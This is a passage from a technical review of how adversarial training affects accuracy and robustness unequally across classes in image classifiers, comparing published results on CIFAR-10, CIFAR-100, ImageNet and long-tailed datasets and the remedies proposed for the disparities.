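Xu and colleagues argue that the wider disparity is more than a by-product of lower average accuracy, but they support this only with their Gaussian model. A more direct test would compare an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one whose average accuracy is equally low, for example because it was trained on fewer images.

Benz and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 images with natural corruptions such as fog, frost and blur. Several of the corruptions lowered its average accuracy to between 74% and 87%, a range that includes the standard accuracy of typical adversarially trained networks. Under most of these, accuracy was lowest on dogs, whereas under adversarial attack it was lowest on cats. The class with the lowest accuracy therefore depends on the cause of the errors as well as their number. But because the images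 were altered, the experiment does not show how large the disparity between classes would be in an equally inaccurate ordinary network on unaltered images.

Robust networks with almost the same average accuracy can also have very different disparities between classes. Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 had an average error of 15.5% on unperturbed images and a worst-class error of 33.8%. With a method that gives more weight to classes with high errors, the average was 16.0% and the worst-class error was 22.5%. Ordinary adversarial training may still produce a typical disparity.

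Both disparities also depend on the network's architecture. Benz, Zhang and colleagues measured them for a ResNet-56 and a WideResNet-28-10 in *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*. The table combines their results with those of Xu and colleagues. All four networks were trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD at 8/255, and each disparity is the gap between the best and worst class in percentage points.

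| Network | Average standard accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy disparity, ordinary | Accuracy disparity, adversarial | Robustness disparity, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 (Benz and colleagues) | 79.8% | 10.7 | 42.1 | 49.5 |
| ResNet-18 (Xu and colleagues) | 83.8% | 9.5 | 28.7 | 48.4 |
| WideResNet-28 (Xu and colleagues) | 85.8% | 8.1 | 21.3 | 47.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Benz and colleagues) | 86.3% | 9.0 | 19.6 | 50.7 |

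Networks that kept more of their average accuracy had smaller accuracy gaps between classes. Measured in log-odds, accuracy in the most accurate network, the WideResNet-28-10, fell by about 1.0 for both its worst and its best class. In the least accurate, the ResNet-56, it fell by 1.8 for the worst class and 0.7 for the best. These comparisons assume that the best and worst classes stayed the same, and with four networks the trend is only suggestive.

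### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

With more classes, some lose nearly all their accuracy. In *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, Ahn adversarially trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-100, again with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Compared with ordinary training, average standard accuracy fell from 69.4% to 49.6%. The best class's accuracy fell only from 91% to 87%, but the worst class's fell from 39% to 1%. Accuracy on chairs barely changed even at twice that radius, whereas accuracy on foxes dropped below 20% as the radius grew.

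With 100 classes, the standard deviation across classes is a more stable measure of disparity in accuracy than the gap between the best and worst classes. In Ahn's CIFAR-100 experiment, it rose from 12.7 to 21.6 points. An equal shift in every class's log-odds would have raised it to only about 15 points, assuming those log-odds roughly follow a bell curve. The harm was therefore clearly unequal across classes, even after allowing for the lower average accuracy.

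ImageNet gives a different result. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, started from an ordinary ResNet-50 and continued training it against PGD for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. They measured both disparities:

| Training | Mean standard error | Standard deviation across classes | Mean robust error | Standard deviation across classes |
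|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 15.7 | 94.1% | 4.7 |
| Adversarial | 32.2% | 17.8 | 70.3% | 15.8 |

The accuracy disparity, measured as the standard deviation across classes, rose by 2 points to 17.8, which Amerehi and Healy interpret as a greater imbalance between classes. But its ratio to the mean error fell from 0.75 to 0.55. By the same rough calculation as for CIFAR-100, the disparity would have risen slightly more, to about 19 points, if the log-odds of every class had shifted equally. These results therefore give no sign that adversarial training harmed ImageNet's hard classes disproportionately. It may still have harmed particular classes more than others, since the standard deviation can stay the same while classes change places in the accuracy ranking.

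Mislabelled or ambiguous images could make some ImageNet classes look harder than they are. Amerehi and Healy repeated the measurement with revised labels that allow more than one correct answer. The new labels lowered the standard deviation of the error, but adversarial training still raised it from 12.8 to 15.2 points.

It is unclear why the results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 differ. Ahn used a much smaller network and trained it adversarially for 200 epochs, so the difference may come from the networks and the training as well as from the images.

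### Robustness disparity

The four CIFAR-10 networks compared above have accuracy disparities between 20 and 42 points, but their robustness disparities are all between 48 and 51. One network's accuracy can therefore be much more even across classes than another's on unaltered images, yet about as uneven under attack.

In Xu and colleagues' ResNet-18, the robust error (the error rate on attacked images) is 48.4 points higher for cats than for cars. Of this gap, 28.7 points are already present on unaltered images. The other 19.7 points come from images that the network gets right only when they are unaltered, which make up a larger share of cats than of cars. Such images are most common among deer, at 54%. The network is more accurate on deer than on dogs when the images are unaltered, but less accurate when they are attacked.

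Croce and colleagues found the same weakness for deer in many networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but not in those trained against ℓ2 attacks, so the type of perturbation can affect which classes are vulnerable. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), cats and deer are again the most vulnerable classes of a ResNet-18 under ℓ∞ attack.

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured how robustness differed between classes on six datasets. The largest gap between classes was 6 percentage points on MNIST, 37 on SVHN and 53 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 they also tested four versions of adversarial training against five attacks. Cars were the most robust class and cats the least robust in all 20 combinations.

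Stronger test attacks widened the gap between classes, so a weak attack can make a network look fairer than it is. For a network trained with PGD, replacing a one-step test attack with 20 steps of PGD lowered robust accuracy from 81% to 72% on cars and from 42% to 25% on cats.

Tian and colleagues also state that adversarial training multiplies the variance in accuracy across CIFAR-10 classes by 28, although the figures in their table give 26. This ratio compares standard accuracy after ordinary training with robust accuracy after adversarial training, so it mixes the disparity in standard accuracy with the disparity in robust accuracy. By the same comparison, the gap in Xu and colleagues' ResNet-18 would grow fivefold, from 9.5 to 48.4 points, whereas the gap in standard accuracy only tripled.

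Other experiments by Tian and colleagues suggest why cats are so vulnerable. Under attack, one network labelled 200 of the 1,000 cat test images as dogs. When they removed dogs from the training set and retrained, the new network classified 119 of those 200 correctly under attack. Replacing the background with plain white in every cat test image also raised robust accuracy on cats from 26% to 40%, but standard accuracy only from 71% to 74%. Neither effect has a counterpart in a model where a class is hard only because it spreads more widely around its mean.

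### Whether more robust networks are less fair

The choice of scale has also led to opposite conclusions about robustness disparity. Croce and colleagues divided the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes by the average robust accuracy. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, this ratio fell as average robust accuracy rose, so they concluded that improving robustness reduces disparities. However, among networks with about 57% robust accuracy, some training methods produced larger disparities than others.

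In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They evaluated 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks and five ImageNet networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, using a score that doesn't require attacking the network. An image's score is the network's confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in the runner-up, times a constant, or zero if the network is wrong. They treat this as a lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter the network's answer, and average it within each class.

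Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and dogs in the other four. The gap between the best and worst class tended to be larger in networks with higher average scores, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness.

Their own relative measure, a Gini coefficient, points the other way. This is a standard index of inequality, and it is zero when all classes have the same score. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks show the difference:

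| Network | Robust accuracy | Average score | Worst-class score | Gap between best and worst class | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu2020 | 73.7% | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.194 |
| Augustin2020 | 72.9% | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.435 | 0.142 |

Wu2020 is the fairest of the 17 networks when measured by the gap, and Augustin2020 is the least fair. But Augustin2020 has a lower Gini coefficient, which makes it the fairer of the two on that measure, and its worst class scores more than four times as high as Wu2020's. The two measures also move in opposite directions across the five ImageNet networks. The gap grows from 1.13 for the least robust network to 1.23 for the most robust, while the Gini coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0.30.

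The two CIFAR-10 networks also have almost the same robust accuracy, although one's average score is nearly five times the other's. The score evidently depends heavily on a network's confidence, and a more confident network can have larger gaps between classes without being more robust. The audit is therefore weak evidence that robustness itself makes networks less fair. Most of the networks date from 2019 to 2021, so the audit does not cover the most robust ones now available.

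## Deep networks trained on imbalanced data

When classes differ in size, a deep network loses more standard accuracy on rare classes under adversarial training than under ordinary training on the same images, as the linear theory predicts. The evidence comes mainly from two 2021 papers, because most later studies don't include an ordinarily trained network for comparison. Moving the decision boundary back towards the common classes recovers much of the lost standard accuracy, which supports the idea that the boundary had shifted, but it recovers much less robust accuracy.

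### Making a long-tailed dataset

Most experiments use long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. "Long-tailed" refers here to class sizes, with a few common classes and many rare ones, and has nothing to do with heavy-tailed distributions. The experimenter keeps all N training images of the first class and deletes images from the others, so that class i out of C keeps

$$N_i = N\,R^{-\frac{i-1}{C-1}}$$

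The imbalance ratio R is now the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. At R = 50, each CIFAR-10 class is about a third smaller than the one before it, from 5,000 images of planes down to 100 of trucks, and about 14,000 images remain in total. At R = 10, the CIFAR-100 classes range from 500 images down to 50. In a simpler "step" version of CIFAR-10, the first five classes keep 5,000 images each and the last five keep 5,000/R each.

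The CIFAR-10 test set stays balanced, so overall accuracy weights rare and common classes equally. The classes keep their original order, from most to least common, which puts birds, cats and deer, the three most vulnerable classes in balanced data, in the common half. Ships and trucks, which are among the easiest, become the rarest. Poor results on the rarest classes therefore can't be explained by those classes being hard to recognise.

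### What the Gaussian model predicts

In the Gaussian model of *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, all features get equal weights, so ordinary and adversarial training differ only in the threshold. The paper simulates two features, each with class means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1, with a radius of 0.5 and R = 1, 2 and 5. The earlier formulas for classes of unequal size give these accuracies for the minority:

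| R | Standard, ordinary | Standard, adversarial | Robust, ordinary | Robust, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 68% | 59% |
| 5 | 80% | 61% | 55% | 33% |

At R = 5, imbalance alone lowers the minority class's standard accuracy by 12 points, and adversarial training lowers it by another 19. Only the second drop tests the theory, since any classifier that minimises total errors favours the larger class. Logistic regression followed the same pattern in the simulation, and adversarial training distorted its boundary more as R grew.

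### Both kinds of training on the same images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) called it an open question whether long-tailed data make the disparity between classes worse. The most direct test came earlier, in *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), which compared ordinary training of a ResNet-18 with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, using the step version of CIFAR-10 at R = 100. Standard accuracy was about twice as high on the common classes as on the rare ones after ordinary training, and about 16 times as high after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified no images correctly in three of the five rare classes. A later table in the paper implies a ratio nearer 9 to 1 for the same dataset, which supports the same conclusion.

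Frogs and trucks were two of the classes that fell to zero. Xu and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on balanced data show how much of that fall needs imbalance:

| Class | Ordinary, balanced | Ordinary, R = 100 | Adversarial, balanced | Adversarial, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 95% | about 40% | 87% | 0% |
| Truck | 96% | about 60% | 91% | 0% |

Imbalance lowers accuracy on trucks by about 36 points under ordinary training and 91 under adversarial training. For frogs, the drops are 55 and 87 points. These are two of the worst cases, and the balanced networks come from a different study, but the differences are far too large to be noise. Wang and colleagues also found a wider gap under adversarial training at R = 10 and with class sizes that shrink exponentially.

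*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares ordinary and adversarial training on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at R = 50, using a WideResNet-34-10. Standard accuracy was 77.2% after ordinary training and 62.3% after adversarial training. This drop of 14.8 points is almost twice the average that Bunzel found for balanced CIFAR-10, and it was largest for the rare classes. On CIFAR-100 at R = 10, the drop was 13.3 points, close to the average of 14.0 for balanced CIFAR-100, so mild imbalance may add little to the overall drop.

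Some of the extra harm could come from having too few images of the rare classes, which would hurt adversarial training more even if the threshold didn't shift. As a control, Wu and colleagues trained on a balanced set with the same total number of images as the long-tailed one. The common classes were more robust in the long-tailed network than in networks trained on balanced data. A threshold that favours the common classes would produce this difference. But the control has about 1,400 images of every class, so it doesn't show how a network would do with only 100 images of trucks and no imbalance.

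### Studies that leave the prediction untested

*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* also used both standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at several imbalance ratios. Its discussion of these runs compares only robust accuracy, under PGD with a radius of 2/255. Adversarial training gave higher robust accuracy than standard training overall, but lower robust accuracy on the rare classes. This agrees with the paper's corollary about robustness but does not test the prediction about standard accuracy.

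The result also depends on the test attack being weak. At the usual radius of 8/255, Wu and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had zero accuracy under PGD, so no adversarially trained network could have done worse.

The paper's main tables give standard accuracy for rare classes only after adversarial training. At R = 50, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD correctly classified 12.7% of unaltered truck images and 1.0% under attack. Without results from an ordinary network trained on the same 100 truck images, we cannot tell how much of this failure is due to imbalance and how much to adversarial training.

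### Moving the threshold back

Hu and colleagues' robust rule for Gaussian classes assigns an input to the minority when 2v·x exceeds ln R. Adding ln R to the minority's score moves the boundary back to the midpoint between the classes, whatever the weights v are. The correction should therefore work after standard or adversarial training, and it needs no retraining.

Wu and colleagues tried a version of this for many classes. They took a network that had already finished adversarial training and subtracted τ ln nᵢ from the score of each class, where nᵢ is its number of training images. The best τ they found was 1, the value that the Gaussian rule implies. They also tried several ways of rebalancing during training. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 at R = 50, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

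| Change to adversarial training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 28.2% |
| Showing rare images more often throughout | 58.6% | 24.3% |
| Weighting errors by class throughout | 64.3% | 29.0% |
| Retraining only the last layer, for one epoch, with rare images shown more often | 70.9% | 28.6% |
| Adding ln nᵢ to the scores during training only | 74.5% | 30.6% |
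| Subtracting ln nᵢ from the scores after training | 74.3% | 30.5% |

The last row is good evidence for the threshold explanation. The network has the same learned features as in the first row, yet standard accuracy is 12 points higher, so the features already contained much of the information needed to recognise rare classes. The second and fourth rows fit this too. Repeating the rare images throughout training made the network worse, probably because it overfitted to them, but using them only to reposition the final boundary helped.

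The ordinary network also favours common classes, but Wu and colleagues did not correct its scores. The 3-point gap between 74.3% and the ordinary network's 77.2% is therefore not a reliable measure of the remaining accuracy cost. If both networks received the same correction, the gap between them would show how much of the cost is unrelated to the threshold.

### The price for common classes

Moving a boundary towards the common classes should make the network less accurate on them. This can be measured from Wang and colleagues' results in the table below, which gives standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training. The plain runs weight every training image equally, while the reweighted runs give more weight to errors on rare classes. The figures for the common half are calculated from the overall accuracy and the accuracy on the rare half.

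| Training set | Common half, plain | Rare half, plain | Common half, reweighted | Rare half, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, R = 10 | 80% | 64% | 73% | 77% |
| Step, R = 10 | 86% | 41% | 72% | 75% |
| Exponential, R = 100 | 74% | 23% | 59% | 56% |
| Step, R = 100 | 86% | 9% | 56% | 20% |

In the first three rows, reweighting removes or slightly reverses the gap between the common and rare classes. The rare classes gain more than the common ones lose, so overall accuracy rises by 3 to 10 points. Reweighting adds no new images, so a shortage of rare images cannot have caused the gap in these cases. Robust accuracy changes similarly. On the step dataset at R = 10, it goes from 60% on the common classes and 14% on the rare ones to 41% and 42%.

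The last row is a failure because overall accuracy falls by almost 10 points. The best method in the paper, which also trains the network to keep the features of different classes apart, reached 74% on the common half and 53% on the rare half. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to lack of data, because each rare class has only 50 images. Reweighting also had almost no effect on SVHN, where accuracy on the rare half went from 67% to 66% at R = 10.

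A two-class experiment shows why reweighting can greatly reduce accuracy on the common class in adversarial training. Wang and colleagues trained networks on images of 5,000 cats and 50 horses. Without reweighting, the adversarially trained network labelled every image a cat. When each horse counted 150 times as much as a cat, accuracy was about 60% on both classes, barely better than guessing, so moving the decision boundary could do little more than exchange errors on one class for errors on the other. In ordinary training, the same weights lowered accuracy on cats only slightly.

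Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how well each network separates its training data. An ordinary network can separate the classes completely, and earlier work found that class weights then have little influence on the final boundary. The adversarially trained network left the two classes' features mixed together. For a Gaussian mixture with a large enough R, they prove that poorer separation both widens the gap between the classes and increases the accuracy lost in closing it. Their formula for the threshold has an extra factor of d, the number of coordinates, because the proof takes the standard deviation of a sum of d independent coordinates to be dσ instead of √d σ. Both conclusions still hold after this error is corrected.

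The self-distillation paper equalised class sizes in the long-tailed CIFAR-100 set with R = 10 by repeating images of rare classes and dropping images of common ones. Training on this balanced set raised accuracy on the ten rarest classes from 20% to 35% but lowered the average for the other classes from 45% to 36%. The paper then trained a second network on all the images to match the first network's outputs, while also adjusting scores for class size. The second network reached 39% on the rarest classes and 46% overall. The equivalent network for CIFAR-10 recognised 74% of trucks, up from 12.7%, although it too had seen only 100 different truck images.

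### Larger training radii for rare classes

Zhang and colleagues move the threshold by training with a larger attack radius on rare classes. In their linear model, the sign of the constant b determines which class has the higher error on both unaltered and attacked inputs. They prove that suitable radii can make b zero.

Their method for deep networks, RobustLT, gives each class a radius that increases with the square root of the log of its imbalance ratio, while keeping the average over training images at 8/255. At R = 50 on CIFAR-10, their settings give a radius of 5.6/255 for planes and about 12.9/255 for trucks. All radii start at zero and grow over the first 80% of training. The results below are for a WideResNet-28-10 with standard PGD training. The figures for the two most common classes, planes and cars, are calculated from the published averages.

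| R and classes | Standard, equal radii | Standard, RobustLT | Robust, equal radii | Robust, RobustLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, two commonest | 96% | 96% | 78% | 73% |
| 10, other eight | 69% | 74% | 24% | 28% |
| 100, two commonest | 93% | 97% | 82% | 81% |
| 100, other eight | 40% | 42% | 11% | 14% |

Large gaps between classes remain, although the theorem predicts equal error rates, and at R = 100 the gap in standard accuracy widens slightly. The two most common classes also lose no standard accuracy, although they would if the method only moved the boundary away from the rare classes. Part of the benefit may come from the weaker attacks on common classes and early in training, which would raise standard accuracy anyway. In *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) found that RobustLT raised robust accuracy on the rare classes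 of long-tailed CIFAR-10 from 13% to 19% but left their standard accuracy at about 47%.

Zhang and colleagues report no results for networks trained without adversarial training, so their experiments measure how well the remedy works but not how much harm adversarial training added.

### Robust accuracy after rebalancing

Wu and colleagues' score correction raised standard accuracy by 12 points but robust accuracy by only 2, widening the gap between the two from 34 points to 44. Adversarial perturbations could still make most of the newly correct answers wrong.

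Some rebalancing methods appear to do better only because the test attack is weak. When Wu and colleagues rescaled the last layer's weights according to class size, accuracy under PGD rose from 29% to 39%, but under AutoAttack it stayed at 28%. Rescaling the scores can make the gradient that PGD follows vanish or point in a less useful direction. The robust accuracies above from Wang and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues were measured with PGD, so they may be somewhat too high.

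Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, propose a different cause. They argue that common classes dominate training and push the rare classes' feature directions closer together, which leaves rare images close to a boundary wherever the threshold is set. They also argue that, because there are few rare images, attacks during training move into regions where no real images occur, so the network becomes robust there instead of around real images. Correcting the scores would fix neither problem, which is consistent with the small gain in robust accuracy.

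The errors of rebalanced networks also depend on which classes look alike. Zhao and colleagues found that networks mostly mistake attacked images of rare classes for common ones, as expected from a shifted threshold, but that many of the errors are between similar classes. Their method adjusts scores for class size and penalizes the most frequent confusions, among other changes. It reached 28% robust accuracy on rare classes, compared with 23% for an existing method built on the same score adjustment. *TAET* (2025) found that a network with that adjustment still did poorly on horses, ships and trucks, the three rarest classes, and also on cats, the fourth most common.

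## Changing the radius, the distance between classes and the training of each class

To find out why adversarial training harms classes unequally, researchers have changed one suspected cause at a time on balanced datasets, mostly CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A larger training radius usually widens the gap in robust accuracy between classes, and so does training on classes that look alike. Training each class differently can raise robust accuracy on the worst class by up to 13 points with little or no loss on average, but most of the gap in standard accuracy remains.

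### Larger training radii

Ma and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 at radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16/255, using the same schedule throughout. They tested all the networks with the same attacks at 16/255 and 20/255, so the test radius was never smaller than the training radius. The table gives the robust accuracy of their ResNet-50 under a one-step attack at 16/255, in percent.

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten | Standard deviation across classes |
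|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 | 15.4 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 | 17.7 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 19.7 |

The average rises by 12 points while cats and deer each lose about 4. A boundary that moves towards the vulnerable classes would produce this pattern, as in the Gaussian model of the same paper. (The theorem that Hu and colleagues dispute does not affect these measurements.)

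A one-step attack is weak, however. Under 20-step PGD, the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 has an average accuracy of 3.3%, compared with 28.9% under the one-step attack, which leaves little room for the classes to differ. Raising the training radius to 16/255 increases the standard deviation across classes under PGD from 2.6 to 12.4 points. The average increases proportionally more, to 23.9%, so the ratio of standard deviation to average falls from 0.79 to 0.52. The class accuracies in the table come from the one-step attack, so they do not establish that cats and deer also become less robust against a strong attack.

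Ma and colleagues found the same trend on CIFAR-100 and with TRADES. Their results for the third network, a WideResNet, probably contain a copying error, because the figures for the one-step attack at 20/255 are almost identical to those for PGD at 16/255. Their main tables do not include standard accuracies.

*CFA* describes a similar experiment with the test radius fixed at the usual 8/255 and training radii from 2/255 to 16/255. The effect of a larger training radius on hard classes depended on when training stopped. Around epochs 101 to 120, when the networks were most robust, the easy classes kept gaining robust accuracy as the training radius grew, but birds, cats and deer lost some once it passed 8/255. In the last 20 of the 200 epochs, a larger radius helped every class. By then overfitting had lowered the networks' robust accuracy on test images, and a larger radius reduced this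 decline.

The same paper varies the weight on robustness in TRADES from 1 to 8. Increasing the weight made easy classes more robust with little loss of standard accuracy, while hard classes gained little robustness and their standard accuracy dropped considerably. Stronger adversarial training can therefore widen the gap in standard accuracy between classes too. This agrees with Ahn's CIFAR-100 experiment, where a larger radius lowered accuracy on foxes much more than on chairs.

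*CFA* explains these results with a change to the strong-and-weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose the strong feature is correct for 95% of one class and 85% of the other, while the weak features together are almost always correct for both. Switching from the weak features to the strong one, as adversarial training does, then lowers accuracy by about 5 points on the first class and 15 on the second, harder one, although the classes have the same size and their weak features have the same spread. Because both classes lose accuracy, this model fits deep networks better than the one in which robust training makes the easy class more accurate. Testing this explanation would require measuring how reliable the robust features of real classes are.

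### Classes that resemble each other

In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that some classes are hard because they are similar to other classes. When they attacked a robust CIFAR-10 network, it mostly mistook cats for similar classes such as dogs, and seldom for easy ones such as trucks.

They then kept the cat images fixed and changed the other classes. One adversarially trained network had to tell cats from four other kinds of animal, and another had to tell cats from four kinds of vehicle. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first task and the highest in the second. In a second experiment, they paired birds separately with deer, horses and trucks, in order of increasing distance from birds. As the distance grew, accuracy on birds rose and the accuracy gap between the two classes shrank, after both ordinary and adversarial training.

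Across all ten classes, robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the others but showed no clear relation to its variance. This correlation is weaker evidence than the five-class experiment, because Lee and colleagues measured the distances inside a trained robust network. A network that cannot separate cats from dogs will place them close together, so short distances may be a result of poor accuracy as well as a cause of it.

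In the five-class experiment, the cat images were the same in both tasks, so the spread of images within a class can't easily explain the result on its own. Spread may still matter, because in the Gaussian models what counts is the spread along the direction that separates the classes, and this direction changes when trucks replace dogs.

### Why two classes cannot settle the question

Lee and colleagues support their argument with a two-class Gaussian model. As in Xu and colleagues' model, the hard class has the wider spread, but the distance between the means can vary. They prove that moving the classes apart lowers both the hard class's error and the difference in error between the classes, under both ordinary and robust training.

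In this model, the worst attack is equivalent to moving each mean ε closer to the other class, so reducing the distance between classes has the same effect on the errors as increasing the attack radius. In the earlier two-coordinate example, moving the means from ±2 to ±1.5 raises the ordinary gap from 0.37 to 1.6 points without any attack.

But if the two spreads are equal, the gap is zero at every distance. With only two classes, both are equally far from each other, so distance alone cannot make one of them harder. The theorem therefore describes how closeness magnifies a difference in spread, but it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

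With three classes it can. Lee and colleagues draw three equally wide bell curves on a line, where the middle class is the hardest because it has a neighbour on each side. To put numbers on this, let the means be −4, 0 and 3, with a standard deviation of 1 and boundaries halfway between neighbours. Now suppose that adversarial training discards weak features and so halves the distances relative to the spread, as it did in the 52-feature example:

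| Class | Standard error, original distances | Standard error, halved distances | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (−4) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 |
| Middle (0) | 9.0% | 38.5% | 29.6 |
| Right (3) | 6.7% | 22.7% | 16.0 |

Every class loses accuracy and the hardest loses the most, as in the deep networks that Xu and colleagues measured. The classes all have the same size and spread, and none of the boundaries has moved towards the class in the middle.

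### Opposite choices of radius for hard classes

If similar classes cause the harm, a remedy should shift the boundaries between them and leave the rest alone. The method of Lee and colleagues first trains a network with TRADES for 70 epochs. For each pair of classes, it then takes some weight from the easier class j and gives it to the harder class i:

$$\text{weight moved}=\lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)$$

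Here pᵢ(j) is the average probability that the network assigns to class j when shown attacked images of class i, and λ sets the overall strength. Suppose λ is 1 and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.25 on attacked cat images and 0.5 on attacked dog images. Then 0.125 of weight moves from dogs to cats. If the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.02 on attacked cat images and 0.8 on attacked truck images, only 0.016 moves from trucks to cats. A class's weight multiplies both its loss on unaltered images and its training radius, so a weight of 1.125 raises the radius from 8/255 to 9/255.

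*CFA* proposes the opposite choice of radius. After each epoch, it sets the radius for class k to

$$\varepsilon_k=(0.5+t_k)\,\varepsilon$$

where tₖ is the network's robust accuracy on the training images of that class. At a standard radius of 8/255, a class with 30% robust accuracy gets 6.4/255 and one with 70% gets 9.6/255. With TRADES, the constant 0.5 becomes 0.3, and hard classes also get less weight on robustness and more on standard accuracy.

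Both papers report that changing the radii alone helps the worst class. Lee and colleagues raised its robust accuracy from 21.3% to 23.6% by giving hard classes larger radii. *CFA* gave hard classes smaller radii and raised it from 20.1% to 22.8% with PGD training and from 21.7% to 22.5% with TRADES. Average robust accuracy changed by less than a point in all three cases. The two larger gains exceed the usual variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about a point, but they come from opposite changes, so it is still unclear whether hard classes should get larger or smaller radii. Linear theory supports larger radii, since a larger radius pushes the boundary away from the class that receives it.

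Changing the loss weights works better. When Lee and colleagues changed only the weights, robust accuracy on the worst class rose to 28.1%. When they changed both the weights and the radii, it rose to 30.5%, while average robust accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.1%.

### Penalties for uneven errors

Another way to reduce the unevenness is to add the variance of the class losses to the training loss, as Ma and colleagues do. At a training and test radius of 16/255, this reduced the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes from 11.3 to 10.3 points under PGD, and the average rose from 22.5% to 22.8%.

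*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* derives a similar penalty from a worst-case argument. Instead of weighting all classes equally, it uses the weights that make the total loss largest, within a set distance η of equal weights. The resulting training loss has a simple form:

$$\text{mean class loss}+\sqrt{\eta\times\text{variance of the class losses}}$$

Classes with above-average loss receive more weight, in proportion to the excess. A large η makes training fail, and typical values are below 1.

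In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) penalise particular confusions between classes. They arrange the errors under attack in a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of class j that the network labels as class i, with zeros for correct answers. Each column adds up to one class's robust error. They penalise the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For ten classes, the worst class's error is at most √10 times this norm, and in a million random matrices it never exceeded 1.16 times the norm. Lowering the norm mainly reduces confusions within the dominant pattern of errors, which in CIFAR-10 are confusions among the animals.

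Jin and colleagues chose this penalty partly because the worst class on the training images is not always the worst on the test images. Methods that reweight classes by their training accuracy increased this mismatch.

### Softer labels for easy classes

An ordinary training label gives all the probability to one class, while a soft label leaves some for the others and so pushes the network less strongly towards the correct answer. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* varies only this softness. One ResNet-18 trained on labels that gave the wrong classes 20% of the probability, and another on labels that gave them 5% for hard classes and 35% for easy ones. Robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average hardly changed, from 52.1% to 52.4%. The other eight classes must therefore have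 lost about 1.5 points each on average.

The full method uses distillation, training a small network on soft labels from a larger robust network, and sharpens the labels for any class on which the small network has an above-average loss. The right comparison is the same kind of distillation with equally soft labels for all classes.

### Who pays for the improvement

The next table compares each method with its closest published baseline on CIFAR-10. All the networks are versions of ResNet-18, and the ℓ∞ radius is 8/255. The figures are percentages before and after the change. The last column gives the average change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, for the nine classes that were not originally the worst.

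| Change to training | Standard, average | Standard, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class | Other nine classes, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller radii and less weight on robustness for hard classes | 81.2 → 80.4 | 65.0 → 66.2 | 49.7 → 50.1 | 24.2 → 26.5 | +0.2 |
| Weight moved from similar classes | 82.0 → 81.6 | 65.7 → 67.9 | 49.8 → 49.1 | 21.3 → 30.5 | −1.9 |
| Worst-case class weights | 83.8 → 80.6 | 65.4 → 66.4 | 47.0 → 46.6 | 18.8 → 32.3 | −2.0 |
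| Softer labels for easy classes | 82.9 → 83.0 | 66.3 → 68.1 | 51.3 → 50.3 | 25.5 → 31.0 | −1.7 |
| Penalty on confusions | 82.5 → 83.5 | 66.1 → 68.9 | 49.1 → 49.9 | 20.7 → 33.8 | −0.5 |

The last column is calculated from the changes in average and worst-class accuracy. In the last row, the average over ten equal classes rose by 0.9 points, so the changes in the ten classes sum to 9 points. The class that was originally worst must end at or above the new worst-class accuracy, so it gained at least 13 points, and the other nine together lost at least 4.

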